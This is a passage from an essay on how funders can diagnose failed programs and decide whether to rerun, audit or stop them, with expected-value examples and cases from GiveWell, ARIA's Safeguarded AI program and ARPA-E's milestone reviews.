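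Suppose instead that the theory is weak, with a belief of only 0.02, but success would be worth 1,000. The expected gain is again 6 (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.02 − 10). This argument is easy to abuse, because hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 1% chance, and at 1% the funder loses 2 on average. The funder should also compare the expected gain with that of the best alternative. A rerun with an expected gain of 0.9 is a bad choice if another proposal offers 3 for the same money.

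### What an audit is worth

An audit here means an independent check of how well staff delivered the first attempt. After the failure, there is a 0.53 chance that delivery was poor and a 0.47 chance that it was good. With an audit, the funder can choose to rerun the program only if delivery was poor, which gives an expected gain of 0.53 × 6, or about 3.2. Without one, the expected gain is 0.9. The audit is therefore worth up to about 2.2, more than a fifth of the cost of the rerun. All of that value comes from avoiding reruns of a well-delivered program (0.47 × 4.7).

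If a careless audit always recognizes poor delivery but also reports it in half the cases where delivery was good, it prevents only half the mistaken reruns and its value falls to about 1.1. The audit is worth nothing if programs with correct theories tend to be delivered much better. In the earlier example of this, belief was 0.25 after poor delivery and 0.29 after good delivery. Both are below the 0.31 needed to justify a rerun, so the funder should not pay for one whatever the audit finds.

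GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a program run by Evidence Action, the nonprofit behind No Lean Season, that installs chlorine dispensers where people in poor countries collect water. People have to turn a dial to treat each container. Evidence Action installed about as many dispensers as planned. GiveWell expected about half of the people to use them but now estimates that about a sixth do.

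Evidence Action's routine monitoring had not shown the problem. GiveWell became suspicious when a separate study in Kenya, partly in the same areas, found much lower chlorine use. Evidence Action then collected new data independently of its routine monitoring, and GiveWell paid an outside group to follow the same monitoring procedure in the same places. GiveWell concluded that the original monitors had departed from the written procedure, probably in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests. Three or four such errors together made a large difference.

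Even after these checks, GiveWell does not have a satisfying explanation for the low use. It suspects that the habit is hard to sustain. If so, the action theory failed, and the program would need a different activity, such as a device that adds chlorine automatically. But the program also relied on local promoters to encourage people and, in some versions, to refill the dispensers. If the promoters neglected this work, Evidence Action should fix the delivery first.

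Funders can also pay for more information before deciding whether to renew a program. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) describes a survey that made staff less uncertain about a program's cost-effectiveness and that they used in deciding to renew its funding.

### Larger payoffs and less time

An audit is most valuable when the decision is close. The table shows the same calculation for other payoffs, keeping the cost of the rerun at 10.

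| Payoff if the rerun succeeds | Expected gain, delivery unknown | Never delivered | Delivered well | Most an audit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4.5 | −2 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 30 | −1.8 | 2 | −6 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 6 | −4.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 14 | −2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 30 | 3.3 | 0 |

Whatever the diagnosis, the funder should end the program at a payoff of 20 and try again at a payoff of 100. People often misjudge payoffs by a factor of two, so the funder should not decide based only on the expected gain of 0.9 in the middle row. For example, GiveWell predicted that a $17 million grant to New Incentives, a charity that pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to get children vaccinated, would prevent about 4,000 deaths. It later raised the estimate to about 8,000, mainly because the program had cost half as much per child as expected. The original estimate had been close to GiveWell's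 minimum for funding.

Waiting for an audit can also reduce the payoff. If the delay lowers it from 40 to less than about 29.5, the funder does better to rerun the program immediately, even if the audit is free. Suppose the value of an answer falls steadily to nothing over two years, which is possible in AI research. A three-month audit is then worth about 1.2, but a six-month audit only about 0.1. The funder might instead spend two weeks inspecting a few sites or experiments rather than examining all of them.

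Fast progress can also make a result less valuable before anyone has tried to produce it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes such a case. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, was about to choose a team to develop specialized AI systems that would use the mathematical safety tools other researchers in the program were building. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, had come to expect that general AI models would soon have many of the same abilities. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody. ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

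Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools. ARIA also changed the program's goal because a second assumption had weakened. It had hoped for timely international agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only after such safety checks. It now thinks that agreement is less likely, so it concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

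The phase was canceled before it began, so it had not failed. Its expected payoff fell because other developers were likely to produce much the same thing without ARIA's money, which an audit of delivery would not have revealed. It is too early to say whether moving the money was right, because the program runs until the end of 2027.

### Setting up a program so that its failure can be read

It is easiest to prepare for a diagnosis before the program starts. In *A Framework for Learning From Null Results*, Jacob and colleagues recommend planning a trial to learn how to make a program work better, as well as whether it works. For example, they suggest choosing sites where the control group will not receive a similar service.

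Testing the riskiest assumption early can make a doubtful program worth trying. Suppose a funder gives a theory a 0.2 chance of being right, with the same cost of 10, payoff of 40 and 0.8 chance of good execution. Funding the whole program at once loses 3.6 on average. If the funder instead spends 2 of the 10 on a test that right theories pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, and spends the other 8 only after a pass, the expected gain is about 0.6. With a test that is always correct, it would be 2.8.

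It is sometimes better to test a safer assumption before the riskiest one, because some tests cost much more than others. Say a tutoring program will work only if pupils attend, which is 70% likely and costs 2 to test, and the lessons raise scores, which is 50% likely and costs 8 to test. The funder needs the second test only if the first assumption holds, so starting with attendance costs 7.6 on average, while starting with the lessons costs 9.

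Evaluators also need to measure the steps between the activity and the outcome, as J-PAL's *Nurturing the null* recommends. A comparison group helps even when randomization is impossible. The nonprofit Results for Development helped Tanzania's government keep its health facilities stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. Availability rose from about 50% to 90% between 2017 and 2022. GiveWell found that the availability of several medicines the project had not targeted also rose, but more slowly. That suggests the project helped, though amoxicillin's availability may have risen faster for some other reason.

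A checklist helps outsiders check whether a program met the minimum standard of delivery. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide from a research network on politics and governance, gives the example of a counseling program whose format varies without a plan. Nobody can then tell whether counseling does not work or only some of the formats failed.

The standard for implementation should allow for ordinary problems. GiveWell sent surveyors to parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo where mosquito net distributions had gone badly, and they heard of fraud, favoritism and nets used to build rafts. Yet a separate GiveWell analysis, based on when campaigns reached each province, suggested that the nets reduced child deaths by about as much as GiveWell had predicted, roughly 25%. Under a standard that no distribution could meet, this program would have counted as an implementation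 failure.

A stopping rule states what result, by what date, will end or shrink the program, and who will decide. For example, work on a lie detector for AI models might stop after nine months unless the detector catches more lies than simply questioning the model again does, on a test set that another team has built. The rule's reliability depends on the test's. If a study has a 23% chance of detecting a real effect, as the average large education trial did, a rule that ends every program without a clear effect will end 77% of the programs that work.

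The best evidence that this kind of planning changes decisions comes from start-ups and other small firms. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomized trials with 759 firms in Italy and Britain. Everyone received the same number of training sessions on the same business tools, but instructors also taught the treatment group to state a theory of why the business would work, derive hypotheses from it and test them. One founder believed that customers wanted solutions to their problems, not technical details, and tested this by advertising memory cards for particular devices. Sales of those cards rose well above sales of the other cards.

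The training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project. They were also more likely to make one or two major changes to the business, and less likely to make none or more than two. Revenue grew faster on average in the trained group. These results support writing down a theory and testing it. They don't show that the abandoned ideas were bad, because Camuffo and colleagues followed firms for at most 16 months and could not observe what the abandoned projects would have earned. The results also may not carry over to research teams, because founders risk their own time, while a research team may be spending someone else's money.

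### Milestones at ARPA-E

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy technologies that are too risky or early for private investors. The agency has been fairly lenient in practice, although its parent department, the Department of Energy (2025), describes the agency's milestones as "strict" and says they allow it to move money rapidly to the most promising technologies.

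The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that program directors, who manage the projects, review each one every quarter and give it a rating: green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major milestones and may not recover. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, but only 25 of the 440 completed projects had ended early. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 34% had a better rating in the next.

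When a team misses a milestone, the program director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, postpone it or remove it. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. On average, projects also gained half a year and $0.2 million in funding. The agency has no fixed rule for ending projects, such as stopping after two red quarters, and some projects with consecutive red quarters recovered and ran to the end. The National Academies defend this discretion because a team might miss milestones for a temporary reason, such as the lead researcher being ill for a few months.

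But a project can turn from red to green either because the team solved its problem or because the director made the milestone easier. ARPA-E did not systematically record why it changed milestones, so outsiders cannot tell how often each happened. A short written reason for every change would let others check the director's decisions without limiting the director's freedom to make them.

In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that ARPA-E changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budgets or timelines had been cut were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. Staff may therefore have cut the right projects, though the cuts themselves could have disrupted the work.

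In separate research, Goldstein and Kearney found that the agency's program directors tend to fund proposals on which experts disagree, without a significant loss in short-term performance. Because the agency can stop projects early, it loses less money when such choices go wrong.

A new National Academies assessment, reported in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), also favors the agency. It found that companies with an ARPA-E award gained more patents and more later funding than rejected applicants. Part of the difference may be because ARPA-E picks better companies. The comparison also covers the whole award, including the money, so it can't show how much the milestones contribute. The assessment recommends that the agency do more to communicate what it learns from projects that miss their milestones.

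### Published reviews of past grants

GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes another approach. Typically two to three years after making a grant, GiveWell compares the results with its expectations and publishes the comparison. Its staff discussed four of these reviews in June 2026. One program had done about twice as well as forecast, the chlorine dispensers had done much worse, and the other two had done about as well as expected or slightly better.

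When a funder publishes a forecast and later reports how far off it was, outsiders can check its work. GiveWell found a mistake in its own New Incentives review 12 days after publishing it, and corrected the page. But GiveWell's own staff still judge its grants, and the figure of 8,000 deaths is an estimate that combines program data with older research, not a count of deaths. GiveWell says the reviews have changed how it works, but nobody has tested whether funders who publish such reviews make better grants afterward.

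### Slow ideas and small teams

A common objection to stopping rules is that they end good ideas that need a long time. According to the economist Gustavo Manso, whom the National Academies cite, short-term rewards and strict termination rules can work well for improving a known technology, but discovering a new one requires tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon. For example, a rule that ended all work on removing amyloid after several failed trials would have ended it before lecanemab and donanemab, but would also have freed many years of money for other approaches to Alzheimer's.

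The usual reply is to stop the large program but keep a small team. For the program that staff delivered well, belief in the theory is 0.167 and a full rerun would lose 4.7 on average. Suppose a small team costs 0.5, and the funder pays for a full rerun only if the team finds a sign that the theory is right, such as a method that finally changes the mediator. The team has a 30% chance of finding such a sign if the theory is right and a 5% chance of finding a misleading one if it is wrong. The expected gain is then about 0.2, so keeping the small team is slightly better than ending the work completely and much better than repeating the full program.

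The gain is small and depends on invented numbers, but the calculation does show that a small team needs a question whose answer could justify a larger program. Someone outside the team should judge the answer. The team also needs its own end date, because 20 such teams cost as much as one full rerun.

A small team is less useful for ideas that work only at a large scale. For example, three people with a few chips could have learned little about the more ambitious ideas of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The funder might do better to end such work and pay the researchers to write down what they tried and where each attempt stopped. The funder could also name the development that would justify starting again, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of the experiment.
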